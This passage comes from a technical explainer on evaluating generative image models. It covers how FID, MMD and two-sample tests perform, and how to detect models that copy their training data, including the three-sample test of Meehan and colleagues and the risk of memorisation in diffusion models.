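The 51% mixture is the closest to the truth, but Lim and colleagues report that a different candidate had the lowest FID in 73% of trials. That figure makes FID look worse than it is, because the 51% and 52% mixtures are nearly the same, and the lowest MMD also missed the 51% mixture in 48% of trials. If the 51% and 52% mixtures both count as correct, FID was wrong in 42% of trials and MMD in 5%. Neither correction found the 60% and 40% mixtures worse in even half of the trials, so with 2,000 images these tests often can't detect proportions off by ten percentage points.

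Even after correcting for selection, a test's verdict depends on the chosen measure. In an experiment on Chicago crime locations, a flow had the best log-likelihood in every trial. But a mixture of five Gaussians had the best kernel Stein discrepancy in 62% of trials, and the flow had the best in 36%.

### Models that copy their training data

The lookup table from an earlier section stores the training images and outputs one at random. Its likelihood is terrible, but a two-sample test against held-out images can't detect the problem. The stored and held-out images both come from the data distribution R, so the test compares two samples of real data. It rejects about 5% of the time, as it would for a perfect model. If the table holds 50,000 images and the tester draws 1,000, there will be only about ten repeated pairs, too few to noticeably affect the result.

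Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, point out that common evaluation methods give a model better scores for producing slight variations of its training images.

Many papers try to rule out copying by showing each generated image next to its nearest neighbour in the training set. This check is weak. Theis and colleagues found that shifting a picture by two pixels is enough to change its nearest neighbour. Such changes become more likely as the training set grows, so a model that stores slightly shifted copies would pass the check.

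A distance measure closer to human perception would help, and so would showing several neighbours instead of one. But no distance measure would detect a model that overfits without reproducing any training image, for example by generating only a small fraction of the plausible images.

### Comparing distances to the training set

Comparing the model's output with its training data reveals copying. Two independent samples from the same distribution always differ a little, and copies differ from their originals by less than that. An ordinary permutation test rejects the model only if the difference is unusually large, while a two-tailed test also rejects it if the difference is unusually small.

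Stone tried this on a two-dimensional distribution shaped like two crescents, with 256 training points. The model was a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each training point. When the Gaussians were much narrower than the crescents, which were 0.08 wide, the model was almost a lookup table, and the p-value of a two-tailed energy test fell steeply. FID, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and a one-tailed MMD test did not detect the problem. A two-tailed MMD test would also have worked, but people seldom use one. However, the energy test failed to reject a model whose Gaussians were plainly too wide.

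A two-tailed test can also fail to flag a model that both copies and has ordinary faults, because copying lowers the difference and the faults raise it.

The test by Meehan and colleagues avoids some of this by using three samples: the training data, held-out data and generated data. It works as follows:

1. For every generated example, find the distance to the nearest training example.
2. Do the same for every held-out example.
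3. Test whether the generated examples tend to be closer to the training data than the held-out ones are.

Held-out examples show how close a new example from the true distribution should be to its nearest training point. In the running example with 1,000 training points, that distance is about 0.0025 for a new point near the centre of a mode. A lookup table that adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005 produces points that are only about 0.0004 away on average.

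The test also divides the space into cells and makes the comparison separately in each one, because models tend to behave differently in different regions, as *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* explains. A model might copy its training points in one mode and scatter its samples too widely in another. Its average distance over the whole space could then look normal, while the cells for those two modes would show opposite faults.

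Other researchers have used Bounliphone and colleagues' relative MMD test to look for copying. They take the generated sample as the reference and test whether the training data are closer to it than the held-out data are. This gives one verdict for the whole distribution, so faults in different regions can cancel out.

Meehan and colleagues also cite a 2018 comparison of popular tests in which only a nearest-neighbour test caught extreme copying. That test pools training and generated examples and classifies each as one or the other according to its closest neighbour. If the two distributions are equal and the samples are independent, it is right half the time. If every generated example is a copy, each example's closest neighbour is its match in the other sample, so the test is almost always wrong.

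Copying is a particular concern for diffusion models because their training objective rewards it. The network learns to remove noise from a finite set of images, and if it did this perfectly, denoising would always end at one of them. Stone notes that the optimum of this objective is a mixture of Gaussians of practically zero width centred on the training examples, like the narrowest models in the crescent experiment. A diffusion model generates new pictures only because its network falls short of that optimum. But Stone's result comes from a toy model and doesn't show how often trained diffusion models copy.

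The test can also easily miss a model that copies only occasionally. If 1% of its outputs are copies, the average distance to the training data falls by at most about 1%. Looking at the smallest distances works better. Among 10,000 generated images, 100 near-copies would stand out because they are much closer to a training image than almost any held-out image is.
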